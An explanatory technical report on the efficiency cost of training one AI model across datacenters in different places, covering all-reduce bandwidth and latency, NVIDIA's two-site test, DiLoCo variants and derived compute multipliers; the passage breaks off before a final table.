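# Training one AI model across datacenters in different countries: measured penalties and an estimate for a run split between China and rented sites abroad

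## What a training run sends between sites and what distance costs

An AI developer with some chips in China and others rented in Malaysia or the Gulf can give the two groups separate jobs or link them to train a single model. What does it lose by linking them?

Most developers put all the chips for a large training run in one datacenter, because the chips exchange data constantly during training and short, fast cables keep those exchanges quick. Google is one exception. It split the training of its Gemini 2.5 model across several neighbouring datacenter buildings, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In this report, a *site* is one datacenter or one tightly connected group of chips, and a *split run* is one training run shared by sites in different places. The penalty for splitting a run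 depends on what the sites have to send each other, which depends on how a model learns.

### A training step and how sites share it

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts repeatedly. In each *training step*, the model processes a batch of text, split into word fragments called tokens, and predicts each next token. The software measures how wrong the predictions were (the loss), then works backwards through the model to calculate which way and how far to change each parameter to reduce the error. It then applies this list of proposed changes, called the *gradient*, to complete the step. The next step starts from the changed parameters, so step 1,001 can't start until step 1,000 has finished.

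Within a step, though, the work divides easily. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training, uses the example of a model the size of GPT-2, with about 128 million parameters, and a batch of 524,288 tokens, roughly four copies of the *Divine Comedy*. A single chip has to process the batch in 16 portions before it can update the model. Eight chips, each with a full copy of the model, process two portions each. Dividing the data among full copies of the model is called *data parallelism*. Before the step can end, the eight chips have to average their gradients so that their copies stay identical. The exchange that gives every participant the average is called an *all-reduce*.

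The gradient holds one number per parameter, usually stored in 2 bytes. For this small model, that is 256 megabytes per step, however much text the batch contains.

Developers have other ways to divide the work, and inside a datacenter they use several at once. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few of the model's layers, the successive stages that data passes through. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic within a layer, which forces the chips to communicate after every one or two matrix multiplications, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. In a model with 120 layers, that can mean 480 exchanges per step. At 9 microseconds each, a plausible delay inside a datacenter, they add up to about 4 milliseconds. Over 5,000 km of fibre, the signal's travel time alone would add up to 12 seconds. Data parallelism communicates only once per step, so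 it is the natural kind to use between sites, while the kinds that communicate more often stay inside each site.

### Bandwidth and latency

Distance slows an exchange through lower bandwidth and higher latency. *Bandwidth* is how much data a link carries per second, measured in gigabits per second (Gbps). *Latency* is how long a signal takes to cross the link, given here as the round-trip time.

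At 2 bytes per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters has a gradient of 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits, which takes 160 seconds to send over a 1 Gbps link. Light in fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, according to Epoch AI, so a round trip takes about 50 milliseconds between sites 5,000 km apart and 150 milliseconds between sites 15,000 km apart. Even the longer delay is less than a thousandth of the transfer time on this link. A developer can buy more bandwidth to cut the transfer time to 1.6 seconds at 100 Gbps or 0.4 seconds at 400 Gbps. The signal delay stays the same, but it only becomes significant when the link is very fast or the exchanges are very frequent.

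Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, put both terms into a lower bound for the time of one all-reduce:

time = (2 × data ÷ bandwidth) × (1 − 1 ÷ participants) + latency

With two sites, the factors of 2 and ½ cancel, so each site sends its gradient once, as in the example. The same exchange takes 1.75 times as long with eight sites in a ring, 280 seconds instead of 160.

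### Waiting, poorer learning, interruptions

Waiting is the obvious loss. *Compute utilisation* is the share of time that chips spend computing and not waiting for other sites:

utilisation = compute time ÷ (compute time + exposed communication time)

Communication slows training only when it is exposed, meaning that chips stand idle while it happens. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets chips carry on with the next steps while data is in transit. The link carries the same amount of data, but chip utilisation can reach 100 percent because the chips keep computing during the exchange.

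The compute time can be worked out too. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a batch of 4 million tokens costs the 10-billion-parameter model 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. A thousand chips that each manage 300 trillion operations per second, the rate Charles and colleagues assume, need 0.8 seconds for it. Then comes the exchange, and with nothing hidden the utilisation looks like this:

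| Link between two sites | Exchange at every step | Exchange every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 0.5% | 33% |
| 100 Gbps | 33% | 98% |

Making the link a hundred times faster cuts waiting as much as exchanging a hundred times less often. Adding chips raises the share of time spent waiting, because ten thousand chips would finish the step in 0.08 seconds and then wait just as long as before. Longer steps lower that share, so a slower link is enough. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) reports a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model trained at two datacenters. With an exchange at every step, 50 percent utilisation required 49 Gbps when a step took one second and 9.5 Gbps when it took five. A developer can lengthen steps by using bigger batches, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, extra text in a batch teaches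 the model little.

Poorer learning is harder to notice because the chips stay busy throughout. When sites average their gradients at every step, the model changes as it would have at one site. Most methods that send less data no longer match single-site training. In DiLoCo, for instance, sites train separately for many steps before merging their changes, and their copies of the model drift apart in the meantime. The *compute multiplier* measures this penalty as the compute a split run needs to reach a given model quality, divided by the compute a single-site run needs to reach the same quality.

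A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. For a 2.4-billion-parameter model, Charles and colleagues measured a loss 1.1 percent higher with eight DiLoCo copies than with ordinary training. In the same experiments, ordinary training needed about 3.4 times the compute, spent on a bigger model and more text, to lower the loss by 5 percent. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) converts the results into a compute multiplier of about 1.5 for going from one copy to eight.

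The third loss comes from interruptions. In a run that moves in lock-step, every chip has to finish every step, so a failure anywhere stops the whole run. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team simulated such a run on 150,000 chips under the deliberately harsh assumption that each chip fails once a year on average, which means a failure every three and a half minutes. The simulated run spent 72 percent of its time on useful steps, or 88 percent if it could drop the broken group of chips and continue with the rest.

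*Availability* is the share of allocated chip time not lost to failures and restarts. A second site adds its own power cuts and maintenance, and the link between the sites can also fail. If each site is up 97 percent of the time, the link is up 99 percent of the time, and failures are independent, a lock-step run, which needs both sites and the link, can operate only 93 percent of the time. A design that lets one site continue when the other drops out loses much less time.

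Put together:

**total efficiency = utilisation × availability ÷ compute multiplier**

A split run with 85 percent utilisation, 95 percent availability and a multiplier of 1.2 has an efficiency of 0.67. If it uses 10,000 chips, they do the work of about 6,700 at a single site with no waiting or failures. Real single-site runs also have failures, so the penalty for distance alone is the ratio of the split run's efficiency to that of an ordinary single-site run.

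The formula also gives a break-even point. If 60 percent of a developer's chips are at the larger site, a split run with an efficiency below about 0.6 gets less training done than that site would alone, and the remaining chips would be better used for something else.

The factors aren't independent, however. Less frequent exchanges between sites raise utilisation but also tend to raise the multiplier. Combining the best utilisation from one experiment with the best multiplier from another therefore gives an efficiency that no run has achieved.

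### Percentages that do not compare

Reports on training runs give several percentages that sound like utilisation, and a reader who sets them side by side will go wrong.

The most common measure is *model FLOPS utilisation*, or MFU, which compares useful arithmetic with the chips' theoretical maximum. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as tokens per second times operations per token, divided by peak operations per second. Even when a run in one building is working well, MFU stays far below 100 percent because chips also spend time moving data in and out of memory. The "GPU utilisation" on a monitoring screen is a different measure and can stay high while MFU drops. *Goodput* is the share of allocated chip time that produces useful training steps, after subtracting time lost to failures and waiting. It doesn't measure how efficiently the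 chips run during those steps.

Suppose a run reaches 40 percent of peak while it computes, spends 10 percent of its time waiting for the other site, and loses 5 percent of the remaining time to failures. Its compute utilisation is 90 percent, its goodput about 86 percent and its MFU over the whole period about 34 percent. All three figures are correct, but someone who compared this run's MFU with another run's 90 percent compute utilisation would wrongly conclude that distance had wasted most of the chips' capacity, when waiting for the other site took 10 percent of the time.

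Two figures with the same name can also measure different things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21 percent for steady training and 18 percent when the slow warm-up after restarts is included, and it warns against comparing figures before making sure they count the same things. Google's papers use "goodput" in two senses. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team uses it for the share of time spent on useful steps, leaving out MFU. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), which covers all of Google's AI chips, multiplies three parts: how often a job has all its chips at once, how much of that time produces saved progress (excluding work lost in a crash because it came after the last saved copy), and how close the program comes to peak arithmetic speed. The last part is similar to MFU, so the product will be far lower than the other paper's goodput for the same run.

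MFU is still useful for judging a split run if the developer measured it both at one site and across several, using the same model and chips. The ratio of the two measurements shows the time lost to distance, and any problem with the baseline cancels out.

### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

The discussion so far has assumed a *dense* model, which uses every parameter to process every token. A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have far more parameters than a dense model that needs the same computation per token. Llama 4 Behemoth, a Meta model that Epoch AI uses as a reference point, has 2 trillion parameters, of which 288 billion are active for any one token.

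A mixture-of-experts model makes a split run harder because its computation depends on its active parameters, while its gradient covers all its parameters. A batch contains millions of tokens, which together normally use practically every expert, so little of the gradient can be left out. A dense model of any size does about 3 × B operations for each byte it sends, where B is the number of tokens in the batch. For a mixture-of-experts model the figure is 3 × B × (active ÷ total parameters), which for Behemoth is about a seventh as much. Behemoth's gradient comes to 4 terabytes, against 576 gigabytes for a dense model that needs roughly the same arithmetic per token. Sending it over a 100 Gbps link takes 320 seconds instead of 46.

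Within each layer, tokens also have to travel to their experts and back. *FoMoE* (Sani, Cao and colleagues, 2026) keeps that traffic inside each site. It tries to reduce the remaining traffic by giving each site only some of the experts and having tokens skip any that are missing. This cut communication by a factor of up to 1.42 compared with methods that already synchronise rarely. That modest gain came from tests with identical sites and steady links, and the results for models of 100 billion parameters are projections. Until someone trains a large model this way, it is safer to assume that all the parameters have to cross the link.

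That assumption matters particularly for Chinese developers, because DeepSeek's V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, one exchange between two sites would occupy a 10 Gbps link for 18 minutes.

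## Exchanging data at every step over long-distance fibre: NVIDIA's 1,000 km test

A 10 Gbps link is far too slow to exchange a large model's gradient at every step, but a developer who can get a much faster link has good reason to do so. Exchanging at every step keeps the sites in lockstep, so the compute multiplier is 1 and the split run loses time only to waiting and interruptions. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Harvard, considers only methods of this kind, partly because changes to how a model learns make it harder to debug.

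Lockstep training across buildings is already common over short distances. Besides Google, Meta has run such jobs on 100,000 GPUs since it trained Llama 4, and OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5, according to Lockwood's research notes, *multicluster training*. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that Google, Cisco and Marvell are now working on networks that join clusters across regions. Between Meta's buildings, 99 percent of messages arrive within 85 microseconds, whereas NVIDIA tested a link with more than a hundred times that delay.

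### Chicago and Ashburn

NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, a dense model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 of its GPUs in an Oracle datacenter in Chicago. It then trained the same model on the same number of GPUs, with half in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The split run ran at over 96 percent of the single-site speed, and MFU fell from 51 to 49 percent.

The measured round trip was 21 milliseconds. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 km of fibre and back, so the cable route is probably much longer than the straight-line distance, and network equipment may add some delay.

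NVIDIA's account omits the link's capacity, the batch size, the GPU model, the length of the run and any record of failures. The 96 percent figure therefore measures the effect of waiting, but can't be used to estimate how often a second site would interrupt a run lasting months.

Three pieces of software kept the waiting so low. The most important is a hierarchical all-reduce, which does as much of the averaging as possible before anything leaves the building:

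1. Within each site, the GPUs add up their gradients and divide the result, so that each GPU holds the site's total for one slice of the model.
2. Each GPU exchanges its slice with the GPU that holds the same slice at the other site. Both now have the total for the whole run.
3. Within each site, the GPUs share the finished slices with one another.

Only the second stage uses the long link, and it carries one gradient per site in each direction, however many GPUs the site has.

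NVIDIA also changed how it stored the optimizer state, the running statistics that determine how far each parameter moves. Training software often splits a single copy across all the GPUs in a run to save memory. In the two-site run, each site kept a complete copy so that it could update the model on its own once it had the averaged gradient.

The third piece overlaps the exchange with computation. Each GPU works backwards through the model, so it finishes the gradient for the last layers before the earlier ones. NVIDIA's software cuts the gradient into chunks and sends each one while the GPUs keep computing.

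The link's unreported capacity can be estimated. At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradient comes to 5.4 terabits. If the GPUs were H100s and each batch held 8 million tokens, a step at 51 percent MFU took about 10.5 seconds. Spreading the exchange over the entire step would require about 520 Gbps. The real link must have been faster than that, because the first chunk can't leave until the GPUs have nearly finished the batch. If none of the exchange overlapped with computation, it would have to fit into the 0.4 seconds by which the split run's steps were longer, which would require about 13 terabits per second (Tbps). The 21-millisecond delay is 0.2 percent of the step, so it hardly matters in either case.

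A long link can limit a connection's speed, because a network card can have only so much data in transit before it needs an acknowledgement. Li and colleagues give the example of an NVIDIA card that allows 2 megabytes in transit per connection when it spreads packets over several routes. A delay of 1 millisecond caps that connection at 16 Gbps, and a delay of 10 milliseconds would cap it at 1.6 Gbps. Reaching hundreds of gigabits per second therefore means opening many connections from many machines. NVIDIA's *NCCL Deep Dive* explains how the company's communication library spreads traffic between sites over different machines. In its example, this reduces the load from 1.6 Tbps on a single connection to 400 Gbps per connection.

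### A simulation with the opposite result

*Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) found that lockstep training at 1,000 km is close to useless. The researchers, who work at the optical fibre maker Corning, simulated two datacenters training GPT-3 models of 13 and 175 billion parameters with data parallelism, on up to 8,192 A100 or H100 GPUs in total. The sites were 0.3 to 1,000 km apart and joined by an 800 Gbps link. The simulator tracked when each computation and message started and finished.

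Below 10 km, the chips did nearly all their communication while computing. Beyond that, this overlap fell steeply. At 1,000 km, training the larger model on H100s took about 26 times as long as at 0.3 km. Hollow-core fibre, in which light travels about 50 percent faster, reduced this to 17 times. In a smaller simulation with 256 GPUs, doubling the link's capacity improved the overlap by less than one percentage point, so the delay came from the signals' travel time rather than limited capacity. The paper puts the best distance between sites at 10 to 100 km.

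At 1,000 km, one source reports a loss of 4 percent and another a slowdown of 26 times. A round trip over that distance of fibre takes 10 milliseconds, so stretching a one-second step to 26 seconds would require the chips to wait for 2,500 round trips, one after another. The larger figure comes from a simulation in which the software exchanged each layer's gradient separately. The usual practice of combining layers into larger messages was left for future work.

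Such waits accumulated quickly in a simulation by Li and colleagues, which arranged data-parallel groups of 1,024 GPUs in rings running through two buildings. Each exchange took about a thousand small hops, and each step needed 62 exchanges, so a link delay of 1 millisecond dominated the communication time. NVIDIA's site-first exchange avoids most crossings between sites.

The Corning simulation also makes distance look worse than it is by assuming that GPUs compute at their theoretical peak, about twice the speed NVIDIA achieved. This halves the computing time that can overlap with sending messages. An inconsistency casts doubt on the exact figures too. The slowdown at 1,000 km was 26 times for H100s but only about 4 times for A100s. Since the simulated H100s are 3.2 times as fast, the H100 cluster would need twice as long per step as the A100 cluster, yet the paper states that H100 clusters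 still finish each step sooner. NVIDIA's measurement deserves more weight because it was made on real hardware. The simulation is better evidence of what happens when a developer runs ordinary single-site software over a long cable.

Packet loss is a more serious worry, because it affects good software too. Li and colleagues observed packet loss between Meta's regions at more than 20 times the rate inside a building. In their simulation, raising the delay from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond (roughly 200 km of fibre) lengthened a step by 7 percent when no packets were lost. When the link lost one packet in 5,000, the same change lengthened it by 30 percent, because the sender needs a round trip to detect a loss. NVIDIA's route had a far longer delay, so its 96 percent probably depended on a link that lost very few packets.

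### Ten gigawatts on a ring of fibre

Epoch AI worked out what lockstep training would require at a much larger scale. The hypothetical run would draw 10 gigawatts, about as much power as all the NVIDIA AI chips installed at the end of 2024 needed. The calculation uses 23 sites, although the article's subtitle mentions a dozen. Each site is next to a gas power plant in the eastern half of the United States with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and a 4,800 km ring of new fibre connects the sites.

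The sites train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active per token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI extrapolates from published experiments to a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. Training therefore takes about 1.8 million steps, each of which must take 4.8 seconds to finish in 100 days. Epoch AI allows the exchange to add at most 5 percent to each step, or about a quarter of a second, and assumes no overlap with computation.

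Signals take 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring, well within the limit. Sending the gradient is harder because it comes to 1.15 petabits (1,150 terabits). To send it in time, each pair of neighbours needs a link of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. The whole exchange would then take about 220 milliseconds.

Even so, the network is cheap compared with the datacenters. Burying the fibre along highways would cost about $290 million and the switches another $120 million. The $410 million total is less than 1 percent of the $90 billion that Epoch AI estimates for building the sites, excluding chips.

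The link capacity in this example depends heavily on the assumed batch size. If the critical batch size were half as large, the run would need twice as many steps in the same 100 days, and links twice as fast. Hiding the exchange by spreading it over the full 4.8 seconds would make a much bigger difference, reducing the required capacity to about 240 Tbps, but that still exceeds the capacity of the whole MAREA cable. The low price applies to a company laying its own fibre on land within one country, so it can't be used to estimate the price of capacity on a shared undersea cable.

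### Dividing the model's layers between regions

A developer could instead use pipeline parallelism between sites, with the first half of the layers in one country and the second half in another. Only the intermediate results at the boundary then cross the link, which is usually much less data than a full gradient. The trouble is that they have to cross for every micro-batch, the small portions into which the software divides a batch, and the next site can't work on a portion until it arrives. Zhang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training*, express the time for one step in a formula that amounts to:

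step time = 2 × (time for the first micro-batch to pass through + (number of micro-batches − 1) × slowest stage or link)

The factor of 2 covers the forward and backward passes. A single slow link holds back every GPU in the pipeline. In the paper's example, each GPU computes for 50 milliseconds per micro-batch of a 70-billion-parameter model, but 30 megabytes of results take 1,200 milliseconds to cross a 200 Mbps link, leaving the GPUs idle 96 percent of the time. A steady 4.8 Gbps would be enough to keep up, whereas one gradient exchange for the same model would take almost four minutes at that speed. Pipelines can therefore work with less bandwidth, but they slow down more when the link is unreliable. On the link that lost one packet in 5,000, the longer delay lengthened Li and colleagues' simulated step by 93 percent with a pipeline between buildings, compared with 30 percent with data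 parallelism. *GeoPipe* (2025), which designs a pipeline together with its optical network, calls predictable network performance a prerequisite.

Whether data parallelism or a pipeline is faster can depend on the type of model. Li and colleagues compared the two on links with a sixteenth of the full bandwidth. Data parallelism was 28 percent faster for a dense model with 17 billion parameters. The pipeline was 49 percent faster for a 40-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts, because adding experts enlarges the gradient but not the intermediate results. A pipeline could therefore suit a model like DeepSeek's V3. But Meta ran the mixture-of-experts test on 128 GPUs, with much shorter delays than on an international route, and longer delays could slow a pipeline more because it has many more points at which it may have to wait for data.

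### What capacity lockstep needs, and who has it

For data parallelism, the minimum link capacity is the size of the gradient divided by the length of a step. A model the size of DeepSeek's V3 has a gradient of 10.7 terabits, so it needs at least 1.1 Tbps with 10-second steps, or about 360 Gbps with 30-second steps, even if the software overlaps the exchange perfectly with computation. Using fewer chips would lengthen the steps but slow the run. Larger batches would also lengthen them, but help only up to the critical batch size. A large lockstep run therefore needs hundreds of gigabits to several terabits per second, continuously for weeks. The capacity must also be dedicated, because other customers' traffic causes congestion and lost packets. Epoch AI calculates that an ordinary 10 Gbps business internet connection could send the gradient of a 560-million-parameter model in one second,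 and V3 is 1,200 times that size.

Links of the necessary capacity exist on land. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a commercial cluster with 136 Tbps between two sites 83 km apart. Microsoft's network for its AI datacenters supports up to 400 Tbps, according to a company keynote that Lockwood quotes.

None of these lockstep results involves sites in more than one country. NVIDIA's two sites are both in the United States, as are all 23 in Epoch AI's illustration. NTT Docomo Business connects eight datacenters, all in Japan, over more than 2,000 km. CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, reports that an all-reduce between Tokyo and Osaka filled the 100 Gbps line, but that test covered only communication. Chinese operators have also tried training between distant sites within China.

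The closest thing to an international case is a link of about 3,000 km between Japan and Taiwan, which carries 100 Gbps with a round trip of 34 milliseconds, according to insideHPC's *NTT* (2024). NTT (2025) describes a demonstration in which Chunghwa Telecom, its Taiwanese partner, used the link to send training data to remote GPUs. Synchronising two halves of one training run is a different task, and the link would be too slow for it at NVIDIA's scale. One gradient exchange for the 340-billion-parameter model would take 54 seconds. With the estimated 10.5 seconds of computing per step, the GPUs would be busy less than a fifth of the time, even if computing and communication overlapped perfectly.

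## DiLoCo experiments: the cost of synchronising rarely

A slow link becomes usable if the sites exchange data less often. With one exchange every 100 steps, the chips training the 340-billion-parameter model over the link between Japan and Taiwan would compute for about 1,050 seconds and then wait for 54, so they would be busy 95 percent of the time. Between exchanges, however, the sites would be training two slightly different models.

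The best-known method of this kind is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind (*DiLoCo*, 2023). They adapted it from federated learning, in which many phones train a shared model while each phone's data stays on that phone.

### One round of DiLoCo

Every site holds a full copy of the model. Training repeats the following round, where M is the number of sites, H the number of steps each site takes alone (the *inner steps*) and θ the shared parameters:

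1. All sites start from the same θ.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data. At every step it computes a gradient and passes it to AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, which sets the size of each parameter's change from running averages of past gradients. Site m ends with its own parameters, θₘ.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The result is its *pseudo-gradient*: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
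4. The sites average their pseudo-gradients in an all-reduce: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.
5. Each site applies the same outer update, which uses a technique called Nesterov momentum. A running total, b, carries over part of the earlier rounds: b ← μb + Δ. The new shared parameters are θ ← θ − η(Δ + μb).

The outer learning rate η determines how far the shared model moves, and μ determines how much of the earlier movement it keeps. The 2023 experiments used η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9.

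Suppose one parameter starts the first round at 1.00, and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Averaging the two sites' values would set the parameter to 0.92. The outer update instead subtracts 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08), or about 0.106, and sets it to 0.894. If later rounds move the parameter in the same direction, b grows and the parameter moves further each round.

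Only step 4 uses the long-distance link. A pseudo-gradient has one number per parameter, so it is as large as an ordinary gradient, but the sites send it only once every H steps. Each site keeps its own AdamW running averages, because sending them would triple the traffic, and Douillard and colleagues found no significant benefit from sharing them.

### Why the copies drift apart

Two sites begin a round with identical parameters but train on different text. After one step their copies differ slightly, so they compute their second gradients from different starting points, and the difference grows until the next exchange. When the sites average their changes, the conflicting parts cancel out, partly wasting the computation that produced them. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) compares this to merging models fine-tuned for different tasks,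 where the changes also interfere with one another.

The sites' changes to the model, called pseudo-gradients, have little in common. In their 2025 paper on Streaming DiLoCo, Douillard and colleagues measured the similarity between them on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. It started at about 0.1, stayed near 0 for most of training and ended at about −0.1. When unrelated changes of equal size are averaged, the result is 71 percent of that size for two changes and 35 percent for eight. This helps explain why runs with more sites need a higher outer learning rate.

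*High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (Agarwala, 2026) analyses the loss mathematically for a much simpler problem, linear regression with a basic optimiser. The total batch size stays fixed, so each of R sites works with a smaller batch and noisier gradients. An error in one step shifts the point from which the site computes the next, so errors compound within a round. Without this compounding, averaging would remove exactly as much noise as the smaller batches add. The terms for the compounding grow as R, R² and so on. Dividing the inner learning rate by √R and multiplying the outer one by √R offsets much of the effect, but this fails when there are many sites or the learning rates are high.

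Agarwala proves that, in this simplified setting, a basic outer update can help even a single site learn faster. Comparing two-site DiLoCo with ordinary training therefore shows only the net effect of the gain from the outer update and the loss from drift. A developer with all its chips in one place could use the outer update too, so one-site DiLoCo is the fairer baseline for measuring the penalty from distance.

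### Early experiments, 2023 and 2024

The main experiment in 2023 used a model with 150 million parameters. Douillard, Feng and colleagues trained it normally for 24,000 steps, then for another 64,000 steps across eight DiLoCo sites that exchanged data every 500 steps. The final perplexity, a measure of prediction error equal to e raised to the power of the loss, was 15.02. Ordinary training with batches eight times as large used the same data and compute, exchanged data 500 times as often, and reached a perplexity of 15.30.

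The baseline in that comparison used its compute poorly, which made DiLoCo appear to have no penalty. When the researchers kept the normal batch size and took eight times as many steps, ordinary training reached a perplexity of 14.72. They acknowledged that DiLoCo uses compute and data less efficiently. Going from 8 sites to 64 multiplied the compute of the split phase by eight but lowered DiLoCo's perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

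In a comment on Matrice Jacobine's LessWrong post *INTELLECT-1 Release* (2024), Vladimir Nesov argues that the 2023 experiments can't show compute efficiency, because eight sites use as much compute as the whole single-site run within 8,000 steps. By then the model has barely begun to recover from the disruption of the switch.

The 2023 paper is better evidence on reliability. When each site's update had a 50 percent chance of being lost, perplexity rose by only 2.1 percent, because a site that missed an exchange continued training from its own parameters. A brief link failure therefore need not stop a DiLoCo run.

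Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024), in *OpenDiLoCo*, made a more useful comparison. The researchers, from the start-up Prime Intellect, trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on four sites for 44,000 steps:

| Training method | Relative compute | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One site, small batch | 1 | 11.85 |
| Ordinary training, batch four times as large | 4 | 10.52 |
| DiLoCo, exchange every 125 steps | 4 | 10.76 |
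| DiLoCo, exchange every 500 steps | 4 | 11.14 |

Nesov estimates from the training curves that DiLoCo with an exchange every 125 steps needed about 20 percent more compute than ordinary training to reach the same perplexity. In the final results, quadrupling the baseline's compute lowered its loss by 0.119, and DiLoCo's loss was 0.023 higher than the better baseline's. As a rough check, interpolating between the two baselines gives a compute multiplier of about 1.3 for an exchange every 125 steps and about 1.9 for one every 500. Both multipliers are probably too high, because a larger batch is an inefficient way to use extra compute, but they show how much the longer interval hurt.

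Jaghouar and colleagues also ran the 500-step version across borders, with eight H100s at each of four sites in Canada, Finland and two US states. The links between sites carried 127 to 935 megabits per second. The sites trained alone for about 67 minutes, then spent 5 minutes exchanging data, so communication took 6.9 percent of the time. The chips were busy 90 to 95 percent of the time, but with a multiplier near 1.9 they would do only about half as much useful work as the same chips at one site.

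The gap can narrow in a longer run. With eight sites and a 150-million-parameter model, DiLoCo was clearly behind ordinary training after 44,000 steps but had almost caught up after 88,000, with a perplexity of 13.73 against 13.68. The workshop abstract of *OpenDiLoCo* cautions that DiLoCo is not necessarily a replacement for ordinary data parallelism, because it uses compute less efficiently in shorter runs.

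### Streaming DiLoCo

DiLoCo leaves the link idle for most of a round, then needs all of its capacity at once while the chips wait. Douillard and colleagues made three changes in 2025 to fix this.

The first was to divide the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronise them at different times. The sites still exchange each fragment only once every H steps, but they never send the whole model at once. For a model with 24 layers, this cut the peak load on the link by a factor of eight.

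The researchers also let each site keep training while a fragment of the model is being exchanged and averaged. When the averaged fragment arrives, the site blends it with its own current copy. A delay of up to ten training steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 percent, and the researchers recommend staying within five.

Finally, the sites rounded each number they sent to 4 bits, an eighth of the usual 32. The rounding had no measurable effect on learning, although they did the averaging at full precision.

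In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, two sites and an exchange every 100 steps, Streaming DiLoCo sent 400 times less data than ordinary training. Both methods reached a loss of 2.45 after 250 billion tokens. For a shorter run on 25 billion tokens, the researchers calculated that ordinary training would take 109 hours over a 1 Gbps link, compared with 53 minutes for Streaming DiLoCo and 40 minutes for a run with no communication delay.

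The three changes partly depend on one another, so a developer can't assume that each will work without the others. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports an attempt to train larger models with the overlap but without the fragments. Training broke down after about 900 steps with a five-step overlap, and after about 500 with the settings recommended for Streaming DiLoCo.

When sites use different chips, the faster sites still have to wait for the slowest site at each exchange. The asynchronous version in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* avoids this wait.

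### Loss by model size and number of sites

The most thorough measurements come from the scaling-law study by Charles and colleagues at Google. They trained dense models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo using one, two, four and eight copies of the model, each representing a site. The copies exchanged data every 30 steps, and nearly all the models received about 20 tokens per parameter. For each combination, the researchers searched for the best learning rates and batch size, so that poor settings wouldn't put DiLoCo at a disadvantage. They then used the resulting patterns to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters.

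The table shows the loss of ordinary training and how far each DiLoCo run ended above or below it, recalculated from the published losses.

| Parameters | Ordinary loss | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | 2.784 | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.8% | +1.7% |
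| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Charles and colleagues emphasise that DiLoCo improves relative to ordinary training as models grow. The table clearly supports this for four and eight copies up to 2.4 billion parameters. The trend is less regular with two copies, where the gap rose very slightly between 335 million and 1.3 billion parameters before DiLoCo gained an advantage.

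The gap stops shrinking above 2.4 billion parameters. With four copies, it is 0.26 percent at 2.4 billion, 0.27 percent at 4 billion and 0.29 percent at 10 billion. (The paper gives 0.18 percent for the 4-billion model, but its reported losses of 2.230 and 2.224 give 0.27 percent.) The two largest models used predicted settings, so imperfect tuning may be hiding a further improvement. Still, these results are no reason to expect the penalty for four sites to vanish in a much larger model.

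### From a loss gap to a compute multiplier

To convert these gaps into compute, one can start from a formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, where N is the number of parameters:

loss ≈ 18.129 × N^(−0.0953)

Since the number of tokens grows in proportion to N, compute grows with N². The loss therefore falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.0953 ÷ 2. Turning this around gives:

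compute multiplier ≈ (loss of split run ÷ loss of single-site run)^21

The 2.4-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.351 with eight DiLoCo copies and 2.317 with one. The ratio of these losses is 1.0147, which gives 1.36 when raised to the power of 21, so a developer would need about 36 percent more compute with eight sites to match one site. Compared with ordinary training, which reached a loss of 2.326, eight sites would need about 25 percent more.

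The same calculation for the other models, with one DiLoCo copy as the baseline, gives these multipliers:

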